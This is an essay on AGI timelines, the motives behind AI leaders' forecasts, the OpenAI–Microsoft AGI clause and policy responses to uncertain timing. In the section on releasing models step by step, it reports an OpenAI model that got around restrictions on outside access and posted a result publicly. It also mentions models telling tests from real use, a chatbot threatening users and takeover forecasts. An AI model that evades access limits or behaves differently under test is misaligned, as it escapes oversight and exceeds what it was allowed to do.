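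The date a forecaster gives can depend heavily on which event they are asked about. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, assuming science continued undisrupted. For automating every occupation, the forecast reached 50% only in 2116. The answers are now old, but the 69-year gap between two such similar questions is a good reason to ask any forecaster exactly which event they are predicting.

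*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to METR's estimate. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. His is a forecast of a disaster, not of AGI. Mowshowitz also found many skeptics.

In November 2026, some outsiders expected faster progress than the companies were announcing. The AI Futures Project's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was earlier than OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher, even though the group's definition is probably more demanding. In April 2025, by contrast, Kokotajlo and colleagues had pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all predicted AGI within five years, to show that the idea was not a fringe one.

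### From one moment to gradual progress

The meaning of "AGI" also changed while the dates were changing. In its Charter, OpenAI described AGI as something one project might reach before the others. In a March 2025 statement on its approach to safety, it said it had once seen AGI as a sudden moment but now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing ...".

In 2024, OpenAI adopted an internal scale of five levels, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organization, and Fortune (2024) asked which level was supposed to be AGI. That December, Sam Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought "and it will matter much less". Heath reported the remark under the headline *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*.

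There are good reasons to see AGI's arrival as gradual. AI is much better at some kinds of work than at others, so any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a company that waited for one moment of arrival might neglect the dangers of the systems it already had. But if AGI arrives gradually, a promise that depends on it has no particular date on which it starts to apply. Companies can avoid this problem by tying promises to specific capabilities, as they do in their safety frameworks.

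OpenAI still uses the term "AGI", however. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and ended his remarks with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Only about a week earlier, Altman had said AGI was in the near future.

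Brockman's claim is doubtful under the Charter's definition, because even in October OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. He could reply that research at OpenAI is much harder than most paid work.

### The contract that needed a date

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, had commercial rights to OpenAI's technology that depended on whether AGI existed, so the companies' agreement could not leave that question to users. Willison (2026) traces the agreement's wording on AGI over almost seven years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

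- July 2019: OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The only published definition was the Charter's. OpenAI later explained that its board would decide when it had reached AGI.
- 2023: Under an undisclosed agreement, which The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.
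- October 2025: If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first.
- February 2026: The companies announced that the definition and the process were unchanged.
- 27 April 2026: The companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's license would no longer be exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead.

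The profit test was more precise than the Charter's definition, but it measured how much money a system could make rather than how much human work it could do. A system that was extremely good only at selling advertisements could have passed. One that did most human jobs better than people might have failed if competition from similar systems kept its price low. Someone would still have had to estimate what the systems could earn, since they only had to be able to generate the profits.

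The expert panel was a more interesting solution because it took the final judgment away from both companies. Deciding whether AGI has arrived is difficult, but a panel would at least have had to choose a standard and apply it. OpenAI didn't formally declare AGI before the clause ended, so the panel never had to decide. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, Microsoft's rights no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived.

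## How those statements are interpreted

Suppose the head of a frontier developer says, "AGI may be close, nobody knows exactly when, and we take the risk seriously." Some people take this as an honest forecast. Others take it as a sales pitch, a request for rules that would hold back smaller rivals, a way to avoid obligations, or a prediction that will attract the money needed to make it come true. Outsiders can partly test these interpretations because each implies something different about what the developer's head will say and do next.

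### A sincere forecast

The simplest reading is that leaders mean what they say. The best evidence is what they said before they had anything to sell, and a late 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete, *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, includes some of it. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The article also quotes an employee of a leading AI company who had discussed the subject privately with nearly everyone relevant and thought their concern was usually genuine.

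If leaders are sincere, their private views should match their public ones, and their forecasts should change with the evidence even when that is bad for business. Sincere leaders could still be wrong, because someone who has devoted a career to building AGI may overestimate how close it is.

### Promotion

*Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that many AI researchers see company leaders' claims about AGI as marketing spin. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments" and says there is little beyond speculation about how big a step AGI would be from today's language models.

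The companies have a large commercial interest in AGI. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, explicitly to pay for AGI research. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes this as the largest funding round ever by a private technology startup. OpenAI's head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas", as Goldman (2025) reports in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*.

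Warnings can also be promotional, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Quartz said Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's dangers might be sincere, but called its timing "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated Claude the same day.

If statements about AGI are mainly promotion, we would expect company leaders to sound more excited in public than in private, and bolder when they need money, customers or recruits. We would also expect them to avoid admissions that would frighten investors. A promoter might say that AI is dangerous and that their company knows how to handle it, but would be unlikely to admit that the company doesn't know how.

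### Rules that favor large companies

Some critics accuse AI companies of spreading fear to get safety rules that would protect the companies that already lead. If a license cost every developer $50 million a year, for example, a company with $10 billion in revenue could easily pay it, but a startup with $40 million would have to close. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is one of the best-known people to make this accusation, and the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance have made versions of the argument. Its supporters can point out that Altman warned the US Senate about AI's dangers in May 2023 and suggested licensing the most capable models.

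On this reading, a company would support rules that burden its smaller rivals and oppose rules that burden itself. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety duties. Obsolete treats their opposition as evidence against the theory, since companies that wanted fear to lead to regulation should have welcomed the bill. But the bill covered only models that were very expensive to train and would have spared most startups, so a self-interested large company would also have opposed it.

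A better objection is that most heads of large technology companies play down the danger. In late 2024, Musk was the only current head of such a company who had explicitly said that AI might cause human extinction. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. This is strong evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, because Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone and would lose customers if licensing drove small developers out of business.

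### Keeping obligations vague

In August 2025, Altman said that AGI was "not a super useful term". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that this was a way to avoid regulation while building ever more powerful models, and that it was smarter for companies to "just talk about AGI in private with their investors". He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug.

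The most telling evidence for this reading is Wired's report, which Goldman cites, that OpenAI staff had debated whether publishing a paper on how to measure AI progress might make it harder for the company to declare that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's contractual rights depended on that declaration at the time, so OpenAI stood to gain from a loose definition that left it free to choose when to declare AGI.

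OpenAI's public definitions of AGI kept changing. The Enlightened Spectator's *Artificial General Intelligence* traces them from the Charter's wording to AI "generally smarter than humans" in 2023, then to a remark in January 2025 that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". The author does not judge whether OpenAI was learning as it went or being strategically ambiguous.

There is also an innocent explanation, which is that AI's abilities are uneven. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points out that they are so uneven that a system may meet some definitions of AGI years before others. Google DeepMind has responded with a paper on measuring AGI better, which Fortune (2026) describes as the latest of several attempts to measure intelligence more rigorously. A rival attempt by outside researchers had given GPT-5, OpenAI's best model in August 2025, a score of 57%.

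If the vagueness is strategic, we would expect companies to be vaguest about words that trigger obligations, and clearer once those obligations end. OpenAI's record fits this loosely. M.G. Siegler, a technology commentator, noticed that Altman started saying "superintelligence" instead of "AGI" as AGI became a source of tension with Microsoft. Brockman welcomed the AGI era only after the Microsoft clause had ended. But by then OpenAI also had a far more capable model to announce, and Altman had already made and retracted a similar claim while the clause was in force.

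Tegmark's prediction that companies would keep such talk private has not held up well, since Altman was publicly discussing AGI again within months. Avoiding the word would have given companies little legal advantage. California's frontier AI law, for example, applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whatever their makers call them.

### Expectations that help make themselves true

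Sociologists of expectations study how promises about a technology attract money, talent and legitimacy, which then make the promises more likely to come true. In a simplified example, AGI requires $1 trillion of research and computing. If investors believe it is five years away and provide $200 billion a year, it arrives in five years, but if they believe it is 50 years away and provide $20 billion a year, it takes 50. Either forecast would come true because investors believed it. But if current methods could never produce AGI at any price, the investors would lose their money whatever they believed.

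Tech Policy Press says promises of AGI helped motivate both a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI and Stargate, a data-center project that its backers valued at $500 billion. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. It criticizes talk that treats AGI as a necessary goal and the vast amounts of data it consumes as a regrettable means.

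Uncertainty about timing can help sustain the effect, which Belsunces Gonçalves calls "deep hype". The prospect that AGI is near is a reason for people to invest now and for regulators to keep out of the way, but because it may also be decades off, nobody can say that the promise has failed. A promise with no date can survive many disappointments of the kind that end ordinary hype about a product.

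*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is about a tenth as long and much more confident in tone, but Barkett finds that both present AGI as the next step in human history, although particular companies are choosing to build it. Both also mention the risks without changing their optimistic conclusions. Altman sums up decades of disputed research and large bets as "deep learning worked". Amodei criticizes AI leaders who talk like prophets, but also predicts that people could live twice as long.

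Barkett doesn't accuse either man of bad faith. He says that reading the essays as messages to investors and regulators is "not wrong" but incomplete, because such essays also help establish their authors as the people who should guide humanity's future. But he has no evidence about how readers responded, and two essays are a small sample. Two people who sincerely believed the same things about AI might also have written similar essays.

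This reading is distinctive because it doesn't depend on the speaker's motives. On this view, a forecast will change what people build whether or not the speaker believes it. The effect can also work in reverse. If a warning of disaster persuades governments to act and the disaster never comes, the warning will look mistaken even though it may have been right.

### Public statements and private fears

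In autumn 2026, several insiders publicly described what AI company leaders say in private, which outsiders rarely hear. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and posted on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately".

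Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the risk that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time key people still at the company publicly agreed.

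If these accounts are right, leaders have been understating their fears in public, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were just advertising. The accounts are much weaker evidence about timing, because a leader could be truly frightened of superintelligence and still exaggerate how soon it will come.

The companies' official replies were bland. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the time called for "extreme caution", and Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Paddo, a blogger, objects that they agreed only about the danger. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wanted to slow down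 without stopping.

Coxon's testimony has weaknesses. He had joined Anthropic only that July, and he did not work on safety. Fortune (2026) complained that he offered no documents or specific examples of leaders ignoring warnings. That is a serious gap in an accusation of negligence, but it matters less for his claim about what his colleagues believe, which some of them confirmed.

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned and, on 3 October, published an essay in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Leaders may be sincerely worried,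 but Robinson's criticism suggests that their worry has not slowed the launches enough.

Hubinger's estimate also needs careful handling because it is a personal judgment, and nobody has measured such a risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The article also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize winner who helped invent modern AI, puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10–20%, and that Amodei sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's figure could include disasters that most people survive, so it doesn't show that he is more pessimistic than Hinton.

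### Statements that cost the speaker something

People are more likely to believe a statement that hurts the person making it. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* explains that Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, so he gains nothing if his warnings raise the company's value. He did gain a lot of attention. Paddo adds that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts, which shows that he planned the publicity but not that he was wrong.

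Hubinger, by contrast, still worked for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios reports that people widely interpreted his post either as a terrible blunder or as calculated "fear marketing". The marketing theory explains why an employee might call AI dangerous, but not easily why he would say that his employer had no plan to control superintelligence. But Anthropic still went public in November, so his candor did no obvious lasting damage. Investors may have taken the post mainly as a sign that the technology was powerful.

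AI leaders' warnings have made them less popular, so if the warnings were meant as advertising, they have annoyed many of the people they were meant to impress. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues that these leaders repeatedly told the public that AI might replace people or worse, and now seem baffled that people believed them. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

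Actions can be stronger evidence of a company's sincerity than words, because they can require it to risk or give up more. The day before Amodei told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon, he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company can't know in advance how embarrassing those findings will be. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training is further evidence of sincerity, if the delay slowed the company down.

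### Timelines and fundraising

Belsunces Gonçalves writes that changes in AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure, but gives examples, not a statistical test. A fair test would be difficult because the companies raise money and launch products so often. If a company did one of these every four months, and a critic counted any forecast made within a month before or after, half of all forecasts would count even if their timing was random. The update to Claude on the day of Amodei's essay may be a coincidence of this kind.

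Altman's record fits the theory best. In January 2025, three months before OpenAI's funding round of up to $40 billion, he said the company knew how to build AGI. In August, he played down the term. But GPT-5 disappointed many people that same month, which would have given an honest forecaster good reason to become more cautious. OpenAI also still needed a great deal of money, so someone making such claims to raise funds would have had reason to continue.

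Hassabis's forecasts have been less steady than Amodei's, even though Hassabis runs a division of Google and doesn't have to find his own investors, while Amodei has had to raise enormous sums. This is evidence against fundraising being the main cause of the changing dates. Hassabis shortened his timeline in October 2026, shortly before outside forecasters did the same, which suggests that he and they were responding to the same technical progress.

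### Spending and the stated odds

The companies are spending as if they expect AI to become far more valuable, but this reveals little about the exact odds they assign to AGI. Suppose a $100 billion data center would earn $90 billion if AGI doesn't arrive in time and $1 trillion if it does. Building it is profitable on average if the chance of AGI arriving in time is above about 1.1%, so a leader who privately thought the chance was 2% would make the same investment as one who thought it was 50%. The spending is evidence that leaders don't secretly consider AGI impossible, but it can't confirm a date.

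Spending on safety is harder to reconcile with the stated risks. We might expect someone who sees a 25% chance of things going very badly to give up a great deal to reduce it. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Benton left for METR shortly before Coxon's departure.

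Hypocrisy is one possible explanation, but Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, offers another: the leaders believe the argument from rivals and feel trapped by it. One way to tell the difference is to see how leaders respond to a specific rule that would bind every company. A leader who sincerely feels trapped should welcome the rule as a way out, while one who is only posing will praise regulation in general but find fault with each actual proposal. The opposition to Senate Bill 1047 counts against the companies on this test, although a person can sincerely want regulation and dislike a particular bill.

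### How several readings can be true at once

Suppose a leader honestly believes that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within four years. She mentions it often because it helps her recruit engineers. She asks for safety rules but prefers ones her company already meets, and she avoids defining AGI because a contract depends on the definition. Investors believe her, and their money brings AGI closer. All five readings apply to her, and her forecast may still be accurate.

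Self-interest makes a statement less informative without making it false. Suppose an outsider gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within five years. An AI company's leader would say "AGI may be close" 90% of the time if it was going to arrive by then, and 60% of the time even if it wasn't, because saying so is good for business. Hearing her say it should raise the outsider's estimate to about 39%. If she would say it equally often in either case, the estimate should stay at 30% rather than fall because she profits from the statement.

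Leaders may also be unable to separate their beliefs from their interests. Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped make today's AI possible, admits in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that he once played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this "motivated reasoning" and says he believed what he needed to believe to carry on. He now urges employees who care about safety to quit. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, believes the company is trying its best.

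If Bengio's experience is typical, people who build AI will tend to sincerely underestimate its dangers. When a company leader says that AGI is close and that the company is careful, the leader is making claims that someone in that position would find easy to believe. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence deserves more weight than such claims because it goes against his own interests and his employer's.

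## What follows from not knowing when AGI will arrive

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but they draw different conclusions. Some want safeguards to start now. OpenAI wants to keep releasing models and learn from each one. Amodei thinks slowing down is worthwhile only when researchers can use the time. Others would strengthen society's institutions regardless of when AGI arrives.

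When AGI will arrive, how dangerous it would be, and whether safeguards would work are separate uncertainties. Engineers in an earthquake zone know roughly what a large earthquake would do and which buildings would survive it, but not when it will come. A company launching a new drug knows the launch date but may not know all the side effects.

### Preparing before the date is clear

The argument for preparing now has three premises: AGI may come soon, good safeguards take years to build, and safeguards that arrive after AGI are much less useful. Anyone who waits to be sure of the date will therefore probably start too late. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) supports the second premise by contrasting AI systems, which improve from month to month, with major laws, which typically take years to write and put into effect.

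The forecaster described above gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within four years, or about 16% in each year. If safeguards need three years of work and the work starts today, the chance that AGI arrives before they are ready is 1 − 0.84³, or about 41%. If the work starts a year from now, the chance is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%. Waiting a year for better forecasts, which may not come, adds about nine percentage points to the risk that the safeguards come too late.

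At a yearly chance of 2%, the two figures would be only 6% and 8%, and waiting would seem to add little risk. So the argument depends on a substantial chance that AGI will arrive soon, not just on uncertainty about the date.

The main objection to preparing early is that people may adopt the wrong safeguards. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this in its own safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements can easily lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that hardly matter, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, criticizes proposals in Utah and Washington to require companion chatbots to remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to AI. He thinks people might learn to ignore these reminders, along with more important ones.

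The example can account for this objection. Suppose safeguards begun today have a 60% chance of working if they are ready in time. Waiting a year to learn more is worthwhile only if it raises that chance above about 71%, because the later start makes the safeguards less likely to be ready in time. A year of research could plausibly do that when people understand the danger very poorly. But policymakers can often start now and revise later, and Frazier would make revision easier by giving laws expiry dates and requiring data on whether they work.

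### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Acting early may mean adopting useless or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The previous edition of their report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt forward.

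Legislators would face this dilemma even if everyone knew that AGI would arrive in 2030, because they would still be unsure which dangers to expect and which rules would help. Uncertain timing makes their position worse, since they also don't know how long they can study the question before they must act.

California has faced the dilemma. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, arguing that regulation should rest on empirical evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) addressed the dilemma, and the state then passed SB 53, a law that focuses on transparency. Anthropic supported it, hoping that companies' disclosures about their tests and safety incidents would let legislators write more precise rules later.

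*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a law like this need not wait. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Thin evidence can justify postponing a ban on certain models, but it is a reason to hurry with rules that make developers register models, report incidents or get outside risk assessments, because these rules produce the missing evidence. If the rules turn out to be unnecessary, the downside is mainly some paperwork.

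Casper and colleagues also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. This is a reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more evidence, though the company may be right that the evidence is weak.

Process rules don't guarantee clear answers, as the ambiguous results of Anthropic's biology tests showed. They also take time to lead to stronger rules, and if AGI is close, there may not be enough time. Amodei wrote in mid-2026 that the risks were "clearly here" and that transparency was no longer enough. He called for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but worried that policymakers were already at least a year behind.

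Companies may ease the dilemma by making commitments now that take effect if evidence of danger appears. A stricter rule would require evidence of safety before release. When the evidence is inconclusive, a company following the first approach would release the model, while one following the stricter rule would hold it back.

### Releasing models step by step

OpenAI's main answer to uncertainty is iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable models and using what goes wrong with each to make the next one safer. The company set out its reasoning in March 2025, in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*:

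1. AI improves continuously, so lessons from one system help with the next.
2. Nobody can predict every problem from theory.
3. Real use reveals problems that tests miss, and gradual release gives society time to adapt.
4. So "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

A good example from July 2026 is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which describes how staff began using a model that could work by itself for very long periods. Although access was limited and monitored, the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. In one case, it got around restrictions on outside access and posted a result on a public website. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that looks at whole sequences of actions. When it replayed some of the situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and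 OpenAI judged the remaining failures to be minor. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's public post, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work. The method was only a faster way to train a small language model. If the post had contained instructions for a weapon, OpenAI would have withdrawn it too late.

Iterative deployment therefore works only if early failures are survivable and visible. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a signed essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the risks of superintelligence, focuses on the first condition. It argues that scientists have no duty to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone just to learn the result. It also points out that continuous progress can be fast. OpenAI itself expects AGI to start transforming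 the world within a few years, and thinks the world afterwards may differ more from today's than today's differs from the world of the 1500s. At that speed, the next model could arrive before anyone had learned much from the last.

Tests could also miss dangerous capabilities before release, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. When one company sees a failure, the others may learn nothing from it. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

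The risk of disaster depends heavily on how often failures start small. Suppose one new model in five has a serious new flaw, and 95% of these flaws first cause minor trouble, while the other 5% first cause a disaster. Each release then has a 1% chance of disaster, and ten releases have about a 10% chance. If only 75% of the flaws start small, the chance over ten releases is about 40%. A long run of minor failures is some evidence that the true share is closer to 95% than 75%, but only if later models fail in similar ways. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive".

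OpenAI says it may restrict a risky model to trusted users, or release technology that the model has developed instead of the model itself. But Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, argued that its March 2025 statement subtly favors releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reports. If he is right, OpenAI would usually release a model when the evidence of danger is inconclusive.

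### What extra time is for

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that slowing AI down had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he argued that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he wrote, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous.

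Amodei's claim about 2023 is convincing for research that needs capable models. If development had stopped for a year, researchers would have spent that year with models too weak to show the relevant problems, and afterwards AI would have moved through the dangerous stages as quickly as before. But some preparations don't need advanced models. Governments could have hired experts, and companies could have improved their security against theft. His complaint that policymakers are at least a year late suggests they could have used another year, even if detailed rules would have been premature.

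A useful time to slow down is also much easier to recognize in hindsight. Ideally, companies would slow down when models are capable enough to teach researchers something but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knew in 2023 when that period would start, and its end date is still unknown. Amodei is worried partly because of the Hugging Face attack, and he thinks that within 6–12 months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Developers who wait to slow down until models are worth studying risk having very little time to study them.

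The second half of Amodei's claim, that pacing makes sense now, depends on how much time researchers need. Writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, not one or two. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60–90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which they consider helpful but far too short.

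If Lifland is right about the time needed, starting work on safeguards early helps less than slowing progress toward AGI. In the earlier example with a 16% yearly chance of AGI, safeguards that need ten years have about an 83% chance of being late. Starting a year earlier would reduce that by only about three percentage points, but halving the yearly chance of AGI to 8% would reduce it to about 57%. This assumes that work on safeguards continues at full speed while progress toward AGI slows. The benefit would be smaller if safety researchers needed ever more capable models for their work.

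Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks AI development should stop rather than slow down. He compares it to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his analogy, Amodei proposes slowing to about 50 km/h, but Häggström thinks the driver should stop. (He later decided that 85 km/h would be a fairer figure for Amodei's proposal.) Slowing from 90 to 50 km/h cuts braking distance by more than two-thirds, which can save a driver who sees the edge some way ahead but does little for one who can barely see past the windshield. So the disagreement is partly about whether tests can reveal serious danger early enough for a company to stop.

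Amodei's reason for pacing also supports stopping, at least for a while, because researchers could keep studying today's models during a pause. He could answer that they would eventually need stronger models, since the next generation may have new alignment problems. In his November essay, he instead rejects stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

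### Institutions and resilience

A policy that is useful on any timetable doesn't require a forecast of when AGI will arrive. This is part of the appeal of the approach Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) recommend in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organizations change will determine how fast AI transforms society. Even if AI quickly finds promising new drugs, for example, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a safe way to speed them up.

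The three researchers also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they see alignment as only one of many defenses. They consider resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these. Bengio and colleagues give examples such as stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. A hospital that can run for a week without its computer network is safer from an AI-assisted attack, whether it comes in 2027 or 2040, and from attacks by ordinary criminals.

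In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier likened AI's probable importance to that of electricity and the internet. A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that superintelligence would bring far greater changes, and suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The second point doesn't refute the essay. A more direct objection is that sufficiently capable AI might remove some of the bottlenecks, for instance by doing the work of slow organizations itself. In first tests by Kapoor and colleagues, AI agents could not yet do open-ended research well, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The group plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

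Resilience also takes time to build, so it still matters when AGI arrives. A government with only two years to prepare might protect the electricity grid first and reform drug trials later. Resilience would not help people recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control, so anyone who takes those dangers seriously will want other defenses as well.

### If everyone knew the date

These arguments depend on uncertain timing to different degrees. If everyone knew that AGI would arrive on 1 January 2031, preparation would become a matter of scheduling, and safeguards that take three years would have to be under way by the start of 2028. But OpenAI and its critics would still disagree about whether early failures are survivable. The table lists what each argument depends on.

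| Argument | About the date | About the danger | About safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | A substantial chance that AGI is near | Serious enough to justify the cost | They take years to build but work if ready in time |
| Release step by step | No particular date, but enough time between models to learn | Early failures are visible and survivable | Lessons from one model help with the next |
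| Slow down once the time is useful | Enough time left before models become critically dangerous | Serious, but not so close that only stopping would help | Research on current models can greatly improve them |
| Build institutions and resilience | No particular date, though it affects what to do first | Society can recover from the harm | Some of them will fail |

Only the argument for preparing now depends mainly on uncertainty about the date. The other arguments depend more on beliefs about danger and safeguards. For example, Amodei and the AI Futures Project both think extremely capable AI may be a year or two away. But Amodei wants to slow down, while the project's Eli Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. They differ largely because they disagree about how long it will take to make such AI safe.

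In 2023, Anthropic described the uncertainty about how hard alignment would be by setting out optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. But companies have published little that would help outsiders judge which scenario is most likely. When the Future of Life Institute reviewed eight AI companies in November 2025, it found no public plan from any of them that set a numerical limit on the risk of losing control of AI.

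## Promises to cooperate with rivals

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It feared that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The two sides would settle the details case by case, and a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

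Among frontier developers' promises, this stop-and-assist clause is the clearest example of one that a forecast can trigger. OpenAI might have to act on it before anyone had built or tested a dangerous model.

### Who would qualify, and who would decide

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", so it would presumably decide for itself which rivals qualify. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since former OpenAI employees founded it with safety as its purpose. But competitors judge each other harshly. Amodei, for example, called the safeguards in OpenAI's military contract "safety theater". A company that wanted to keep competing could nearly always find an incident that made a rival look careless.

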